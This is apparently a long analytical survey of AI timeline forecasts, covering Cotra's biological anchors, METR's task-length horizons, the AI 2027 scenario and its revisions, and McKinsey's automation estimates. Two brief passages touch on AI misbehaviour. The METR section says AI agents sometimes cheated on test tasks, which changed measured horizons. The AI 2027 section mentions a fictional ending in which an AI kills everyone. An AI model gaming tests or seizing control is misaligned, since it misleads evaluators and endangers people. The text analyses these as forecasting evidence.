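Even readers who accept the method can get very different dates from it. Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. The range is wide enough that a forecaster could start from a preferred year and adjust the inputs until they produced it, perhaps without noticing.

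Cotra is open about how often she relied on judgement. She kept the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹ although she could see ways to improve on evolution, and called this "an easy fudge" to make up for other things she had left out. Hadshar quotes her admitting that she had not interviewed a hardware expert or read the chip industry's price forecasts.

Other forecasters' inputs are not necessarily better than Cotra's. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with top records in earlier contests, about several of the same trends. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Cotra's model gives about 2090 when their medians replace her numbers, and the slower growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. But their spending forecast was too low. They expected the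 most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and one had already cost more than that by 2023. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looked too high in 2023, and she had lowered her own expectations in 2022. The superforecasters came closer on algorithms, where they expected progress to halve the computing required every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition.

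The blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that the anchors added little to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, there will eventually be enough computing to meet any anchor. Alexander answers that the model is still useful because it turns the assumption into a date. Nostalgebraist's main argument turned out to matter less than a passing remark that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had based her forecast of it largely on one paper.

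### How the inputs compared with what happened

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander returned to the model and compared Cotra's rates, and those of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, with figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were additional hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

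Both had been close on budgets and hardware prices. Their big error was in algorithms, where they expected gains of about 30% a year and the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling each year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI became 2030.

Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. They measured how much computing six models from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match the best result of 2012. The amount fell by a factor of 44 over that period, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers had been working directly on the photograph test and nobody could work directly on a transformative model. The adjustment was sensible but turned out to be in the wrong direction, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements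 on that old task, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for better algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests onto one scale of ability, so that systems from different years can be compared. It estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that pace, algorithms would improve by a factor of 1,000, the most Cotra's ceiling allowed for this century, in just under four years. Efficiency gains on tests may not carry over fully to a transformative model, so this doesn't strictly refute the ceiling, but the ceiling looks much too low.

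The rate also determines how far a given training run gets along Cotra's scale. Suppose a company used 10²⁶ operations to train a model in 2026. If methods had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods, which exceeds only the lowest of her anchors. If the yearly gain had been sixfold, the run would be equivalent to 5 × 10³⁰ operations, half of her median for 30-second lessons.

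The anchors have held up better than the trends, though it is hard to say how much better. Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor with lessons of hours to days barely changes the date the model forecasts, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. He also argues that AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours without being AGI, which would rule out the anchor with the shortest lessons. This doesn't quite follow, because Cotra's horizon is the length of a lesson in training, and she expected that a network might learn from short lessons and then manage much longer tasks.

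Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He was right that 2050 was probably too late, but he had argued that if existing methods were going to take that long, somebody would find better ones first. According to Alexander, no such shift to new methods has occurred, and the existing ones improved faster than Cotra expected.

### What can be repaired

The NEORIS forecast and Cotra's 2022 forecast both arrived at 2040. When evidence about algorithms came in, Crox could replace one set of rates in a model like Cotra's and get a new date. The NEORIS forecast cannot be updated this way, because the firm never said what its date depended on. A reader who learns that algorithms improve threefold a year cannot tell whether this should move the "transcendental shift" to 2030 or affect its date at all.

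Cotra also made her model easier to criticize by showing her working. Nostalgebraist found the weak input because Cotra had said which one she had studied least. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to check forecasting models based on computing in this way routinely, as they do climate models. Sarma and colleagues also report that most of these forecasting models now predict AGI in the 2030s.

A detailed model can still inspire too much confidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra used a range of values for the anchors but single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Her stated uncertainty therefore covered how much computing AI would need but left out much of the doubt about how fast supply would grow. The best-guess version gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. Crox's corrected rates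 later gave that same year as a central estimate for AGI.

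## AI 2027 and the trend in task length

Cotra's model starts from the computing that goes into an AI. Other forecasts start from what finished models can do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has been doubling every few months. Forecasters who expect superintelligence this decade often begin by extending that trend.

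### How METR measures task length

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

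*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80% on the same curve.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those figures make *k* about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 40-hour tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Extending the curve gives a 99% horizon of under four minutes, so the model may still need checking on five-minute tasks, even though it completes half of those that take an expert about two working days.

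The horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, based on how long the task takes a person. The AI itself is usually several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about that long, always succeeded on a third of such tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

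### The latest value

By the middle of 2026, the test was barely hard enough to measure the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Estimates also depended on how METR treated cheating. Metavert reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

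METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the working-week figure, but it is probably the 50% horizon, which METR usually reports first. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the figure is less certain than the earlier ones.

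Growth in task length has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019, and 130.8 days since 2023. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and sevenfold at the second.

### Extending the line

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 is a 645-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months at four months per doubling, or 65 months at seven months per doubling, which was METR's original estimate.

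The newest figure, 40 hours, is only 5.6 doublings short of 2,000 hours. But if 40 hours is the 50% horizon, it isn't comparable with 3.1 hours at 80%. For recent models, the 80% horizon has been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. At that ratio, the 80% horizon in November 2026 would be 4 to 10 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | At 4 months | At 7 months |
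|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (80%), April 2026 | 9.3 | January 2029 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 40 hours (probably 50%), November 2026 | 5.6 | July 2028 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4–10 hours (80%, inferred), November 2026 | 7.6–9.0 | March–July 2029 | June–November 2029 | May 2031–February 2032 |

The top and bottom rows nearly agree, so on this reading the models stayed close to the trend between April and November. The table also shows that the date is less sensitive to the wide error bar on the measured horizon than to the doubling time. The interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon ran from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, a factor of four, but that range moves the date by only about eight months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves it by more than two years.

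All nine dates fall well before 2040, which is the strongest point in this method's favor. But they are dates when AI would reach a certain score on a set of software tasks, and using them to predict human-level AI requires several more assumptions.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a programmer, let alone a researcher, so a working year is just a convenient target. If the horizon doubled every four months from April 2026, it would reach one month in March 2028 and three years at the end of 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change may have been sensible, but it was a judgement about one model, and it brought his date forward without any change in the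 trend.

The doubling time may also change. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings will take 25 months instead of 37. If each takes 10% longer, they will take 57 months. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a curve whose doubling time shrinks sharply, but small changes in doubling time are hard to detect in noisy data.

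The trend could speed up or slow down. A person who can finish a one-year project can usually finish a two-year one, so later doublings may require less new skill than earlier ones. But *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies already spend a large share of their computing on it. The 3.6-month figure suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026.

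Past doublings also varied in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through that easier range in 2024, so some of that year's rapid growth required less improvement in ability, but this can't explain why the pace held up afterwards.

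### Messier work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. Even within software, the horizon varies greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, for programming that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's. This helps explain how Claude Fable 5.2 could build an operating system yet fall short on Epoch AI's office tasks.

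The November update included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

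The best evidence about real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range those points cover. Still, they suggest that agents were getting better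 at hard tasks much faster than they were becoming reliable on easy ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam makes a similar argument from more detailed data. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon on real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

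Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same work would count as a much shorter task inside a company. If the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold or 41-fold gap would shrink to about threefold or fourfold, which is close to Redwood Research's estimate that horizons on companies' internal tasks are two or three times shorter than METR's.

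A constant gap would delay the forecast by only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. A growing gap would delay it much longer. If the 80% horizon on real work kept growing at the rate that takes it from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, it would not reach a working year until the 2040s. Redwood Research thought the gap was not growing quickly, while Naam thinks it is, and this explains much of the disagreement about dates.

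### The scenario

METR published its first measurements in March 2025. Two weeks later, on 3 April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) released *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, had correctly predicted several developments in a scenario he wrote in 2021, including training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. His co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would come next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

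In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI automates programming, then the rest of AI research, and produces a superintelligence by the end of 2027. The steps come quickly because each one speeds up the next. Suppose superintelligence is eight years away at the human pace of research, AI doubles that pace at the start, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5. The total is 22.5 months, compared with four years if the pace doubled only once.

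The acceleration could stall if experiments need computing power that better software can't supply, or if the AI is good at writing code but poor at choosing what to study. AI 2027 has two endings: one where people slow down in time to keep control, and one where the AI eventually kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres.

Many readers took the title as the team's prediction. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%. The median is the end of 2029, when the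 chance reaches 50%. The title used the team's most likely year, but their medians are a better guide to when they expected AGI.

### Later, then earlier

The team has since changed its dates several times, and it reports them for three milestones. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. This definition is fairly close to that of HLMI, though it leaves out physical tasks and cost.

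| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model, largely because the team now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Newspapers reported this as a postponement of the end of the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, following The Guardian, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

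By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. METR's revised task set showed faster growth in task length, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite commercial evidence, noting that Anthropic's coding product was earning $2.5 billion a year on an annualized basis nine months after its release.

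In August the team added methods that depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

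This is admirably simple, but the starting value is disputed. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey. The date moves to May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and to September 2027 with a value of 4. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates, but their ranges stayed very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

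### The November update

The largest change followed METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one of the main pieces of evidence, which is that the company's scores on its own capability tests began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

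In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, they also gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

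Much of the argument depends on this one study, which outsiders can't check properly because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. At the low end of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 24%. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift towards earlier dates was justified but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

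Lifland's median moved by about three years in three months, so the latest date available in 2026 could move just as far again. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, and this team publishes its reasons every time.

### How the team graded itself

*AI 2027* makes dated numerical predictions, so people can check it before 2027 ends. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and in August the team put it at 70–90%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing and staff.

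The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centres had pulled the average up, while coding uplift, which matters most to the argument, stood at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue at the leading companies had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but a product can sell well without speeding up AI research much. The November estimate, if it is right, is a better reply to the objection, because it puts AI's contribution to research ahead of the scenario even though most of the other measures were behind in August.

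### The critics

Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times in April 2025 that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was actually developing. This criticism was too harsh on the forecast's early steps, which had trends and published calculations behind them. It is fairer to the last steps, because they rest on judgement and nobody has observed an AI system that does research improving itself into a superintelligence.

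In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal raised a more technical objection. One version of the team's original model made each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, since 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one day, so the measured starting value hardly matters. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing the problem themselves, calling it a huge weakness of the method that people disagree so strongly about how much the trend bends, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

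The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario fiction and said it amounted to marketing for companies that want investors to believe AGI is close. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. He also objected that events will almost certainly not go exactly as described, but that is true of every detailed story, and the team had presented its own as one of many possible futures. The marketing charge fits badly with the team's call for those companies to stop or slow down. Marcus may still be right that AGI will not arrive in 2027, which will be clear by the end of that year.

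Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, raised a different doubt. Antena 3 reports that he expects the inertia of the real world to delay any complete change in society. His doubt is more about deployment than about whether the AI will exist, and the November forecast concerns only capability.

### A date that depends on a choice

The team's forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. In 2026 the team also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which people deliberately delay superintelligence. The 2040 in that title is therefore part of a plan, not a prediction like NEORIS's 2040.

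Leaving out the condition that nobody slows AI development makes these forecasts sound more certain than they are. Suppose a forecaster thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so the forecaster thinks it probably won't arrive that year, even though it probably would without a slowdown.

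## McKinsey's automation dates and the delay between invention and use

*AI 2027* forecasts what the best AI systems will be able to do. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, forecasts a later event, when machines will be doing half of the work people are now paid to do. McKinsey sells advice on automation, as NEORIS did, but it has published its method and revised its dates when the inputs changed.

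### From jobs to dates

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, dates the automation of individual tasks rather than whole jobs. It splits about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 "detailed work activities". A university teacher of English literature, for example, prepares tests, marks students' work, leads discussions and tutors people who need help. A machine might take over the marking decades before it can lead a good discussion.

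The analysts then decide which abilities each activity requires, and at what level. The abilities include understanding language, logical reasoning, reading emotions and fine motor control. Experts estimate when technology will match the median person in each ability, and when it will match the top quarter of people. An activity becomes technically automatable once machines are good enough at everything it requires, so the date depends on the ability that takes them longest to reach. If marking an essay requires only language and reasoning, it could become automatable years before changing a bandage, which also requires fine motor control.

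McKinsey then allows time for someone to turn the technology into a product that does the activity, for the product to cost less than the worker, and for employers to adopt it. It bases the speed of adoption on how long earlier technologies took to spread. It then weights each activity by the time people spend on it to calculate the share of all work time that machines have taken over by a given year.

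McKinsey expects automation to come later in India, China and Mexico than in richer countries because of the cost step. Suppose a machine costs $40 an hour to run and that price falls by 20% a year. The machine becomes cheaper than a worker paid $30 an hour after a little over a year, but takes about nine years to become cheaper than a worker paid $5. If the price halves every year instead, the gap between the two shrinks from eight years to less than three. Robot prices probably fall more slowly than software prices, so low wages would protect people from robots for much longer than from software.

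### From 2055 to 2045

In 2017 McKinsey first estimated that machines would do half of the work by around 2055, give or take about 20 years. Its 2023 report lists slightly different figures for the 2017 model and compares them with new ones.

| | 2017 model | 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Work time that existing technology could automate | about 50% | 60–70% |
| Machines do half of the work, midpoint | 2053 | 2045 |
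| Machines do half of the work, earliest to latest scenario | 2035–2070 | 2030–2060 |

The top row changes how to read the other two. McKinsey thought in 2017 that existing technology could already automate about half of all work time, so the 36 years from 2017 to 2053 were mostly a forecast of how long it would take to put that technology to use. In the 2023 model, existing technology could automate more than half, and the expected delay was 22 years, to 2045. The forecast doesn't require human-level AI, so 2045 is not McKinsey's date for achieving it.

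The revision came from the technical side of the model. In 2017, McKinsey thought machines might understand language as well as the median person by 2027 at the earliest. The 2023 report moved that date to 2023. The earlier model had also rated management as one of the hardest kinds of work to automate. McKinsey raised its estimate of the share of work in managing and developing people that machines could do from 16% to 49%, and its estimate for applying expertise rose by 34 percentage points. Its estimates for physical work changed much less. McKinsey had been wrong about both how fast the technology would improve and whose work it would affect first.

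After this surprise, McKinsey narrowed the gap between its early and late dates for technical progress, saying it was more confident that the abilities would arrive on time. But language understanding had arrived before the earliest date in the old range, and forecasters who find their range was too narrow would normally widen the next one.

The two models also use different baselines. The first estimates when machines will do half of the activities people did in 2016, and the second estimates the same for the activities of 2023. If machines had taken over 5% of the 2016 work in between, automating half of the rest would bring the total to 52.5% of the original, so the revision measured against 2016 would be a little larger than eight years. This difference is small but would grow if automation sped up, because each new edition would leave out the work machines had already taken over.

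McKinsey doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios. If machines reach the halfway point in 2041, readers will know that McKinsey considered that date possible, but not whether it considered it likely.

### Why one firm says 57% and another 6%

In a later McKinsey report, *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American work hours. This figure became better known than McKinsey's automation dates. Software, which they call "agents", would do 44% of all work hours and robots 13%. Since physical activities take up 35% of work hours, robots could do a little over a third of the physical work and agents about two-thirds of the rest.

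The 57% comes from the more cautious of two scenarios, so it doesn't show a retreat from the 60–70% of 2023. The other scenario gives 65% for the United States. Still, it is odd that the estimate hardly moved in more than two years of rapid progress. This may be because McKinsey's scale had little room left at the top. Once a machine matches the median person at language, it can improve a lot without making any more activities automatable, if the remaining ones depend on dexterity or on noticing that a customer has lost interest.

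*AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, from the research firm Forrester, gives a much smaller number, forecasting that AI and automation will eliminate 6% of American jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. The 6% must be a share of all jobs, though the text at one point calls it a share of job losses, because 10.4 million is 6% of about 173 million, which is roughly the number of jobs in the country.

The two numbers measure different things, which explains most of the nearly tenfold gap between them. *Consulting's AI Workforce Paradox* treats them as rival estimates of the same thing and reads the gap as a disagreement between experts. McKinsey also has an estimate for 2030, which makes a better comparison. In the midpoint scenario of its *Skills reset for the AI age*, roughly a quarter to a third of work hours could be automated within five years.

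| Figure | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (Yee and colleagues) | Hours of work that machines could do, including machines that exist only in a laboratory | 2025 |
| 25–33% (McKinsey) | Hours of work that machines do, if adoption goes at a middling pace | 2030 |
| 20% (Forrester) | Jobs that AI changes but does not eliminate | 2030 |
| 6% (Forrester) | Jobs that disappear | 2030 |

McKinsey's number falls by half when it covers what machines will probably be doing by 2030 instead of what they could do. The difference between hours and jobs explains another large part of the gap between McKinsey's figure and Forrester's. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* notes that "workflows and tasks aren't jobs". If AI takes over 30% of the hours of each of ten accounts clerks, the firm might dismiss three of them, or it might keep all ten and use the freed time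 to chase unpaid invoices. McKinsey would count 30% either way, but Forrester would count 30% in the first case and nothing in the second.

The two firms' forecasts for 2030 are consistent if employers cut jobs to match about a fifth of the working hours that automation frees. Nobody knows whether that ratio is right, and it can even be negative, meaning that employers add jobs. Yee and colleagues report that the number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI was getting good at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models to help them.

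McKinsey's midpoint for 2030 looks high, though. If machines took over a quarter to a third of work hours in five years and people spent the freed time on equally valuable work, output per hour would rise by a third to a half, or 6–8% a year. In 2023 McKinsey expected automation of every kind to add between 0.5 and 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The comparison is rough, since the 2023 range is for the whole world and machines may already have been doing some of those hours in 2025. But Forrester (2026) doubts mass replacement for a similar reason, that productivity would have to accelerate significantly first. That seems right, at least for a date as close as 2030.

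### How long the delay might be

Diffusion lag is the time between when a technology can do a job and when it is widely used to do it. Yee and colleagues note that industrial robots, like electricity, took decades to spread. Companies have been able to rent computing over the internet since the mid-2000s, but by 2023 only about one in five ran most of its applications that way.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow the same pattern. They count as "normal" even technologies as important as electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants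 to use it has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a better model doesn't make those changes much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor model this delay on the slow electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt the factory around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest where errors are dangerous, because institutions there have good reasons to be careful and developers find many faults only when people use a system for real work.

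If they are right, human-level AI would not transform society by 2040 even if it arrived very early. The doubling times that METR measures would matter much more to laboratories than to everyone else.

The other side argues that AI is already spreading faster than the technologies in these comparisons. In his June 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander uses the personal computer as a benchmark. Computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Alexander finds that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage.

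Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to comparisons of this kind. A computer was expensive, while anyone can open a chatbot for free, and a person who asks it for a recipe once a week counts as a user just like a programmer who works with it all day. This is a good objection to counting users, but it has less force against revenue, because customers who pay by usage pay little for a weekly recipe.

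Alexander also develops Sarma and colleagues' point that AI could help to install itself. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, security experts and special software, and often didn't want to hire all those people. A human-level AI could do that work, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factory. The day after a firm signed a contract, the AI could start connecting itself to the firm's systems and planning how to train the staff.

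However, even an AI that is excellent at software integration can't change the law. Alexander attributes almost all of the chance of a lag over ten years to regulation, but he also points out that Waymo's driverless cars have lost only about five years to regulators, and that many jobs need no government approval. Yee and colleagues provide some support for the last point, finding that only about 10% of American occupations require a skill that the law mandates, mostly in fields such as healthcare, law and public services. In the rest, an employer can automate a task as soon as it trusts the software.

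For physical work the older comparisons probably remain a good guide, because each robot has to be manufactured, while AI software can be copied quickly to many computers. The advanced humanoid robots that Yee and colleagues describe cost $150,000 to $500,000 each, and most run for only two to four hours on a charge. They estimate that companies won't buy such robots in large numbers until prices fall to between $20,000 and $50,000. If prices fell by 20% a year from 2025, that would take nine or ten years, and building and installing millions of robots would take longer still.

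History is also a poor guide if the technology keeps changing while it spreads. Electric motors changed little between 1900 and 1920. Alexander gives an even chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of reaching human level, while his median estimate for the lag is ten years. He therefore expects that in most cases superhuman AI will exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. Better systems could shorten the lag by being easier to adopt, or lengthen it if employers wait for the next version.

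### Adoption, output and jobs in 2026

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 44% said it was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. At six points a year, that share would not reach 90% until about 2034, and companies that are still scaling AI have not finished adopting it. Adoption often starts slowly and then speeds up, so that date may well be too pessimistic.

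The first figure is weak evidence about speed because it covers AI of every kind, including systems that companies were using before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The second is more relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because in their account the slow step is the reorganisation after first use, and there the survey found a gain of only six points in a year.

The effects on output are clearest in single tasks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI), lists studies that found gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output, with smaller gains in work that requires deeper reasoning. A 26% gain means that the same amount of software takes about 21% fewer hours, which is a large saving for one tool but well short of automating half the work.

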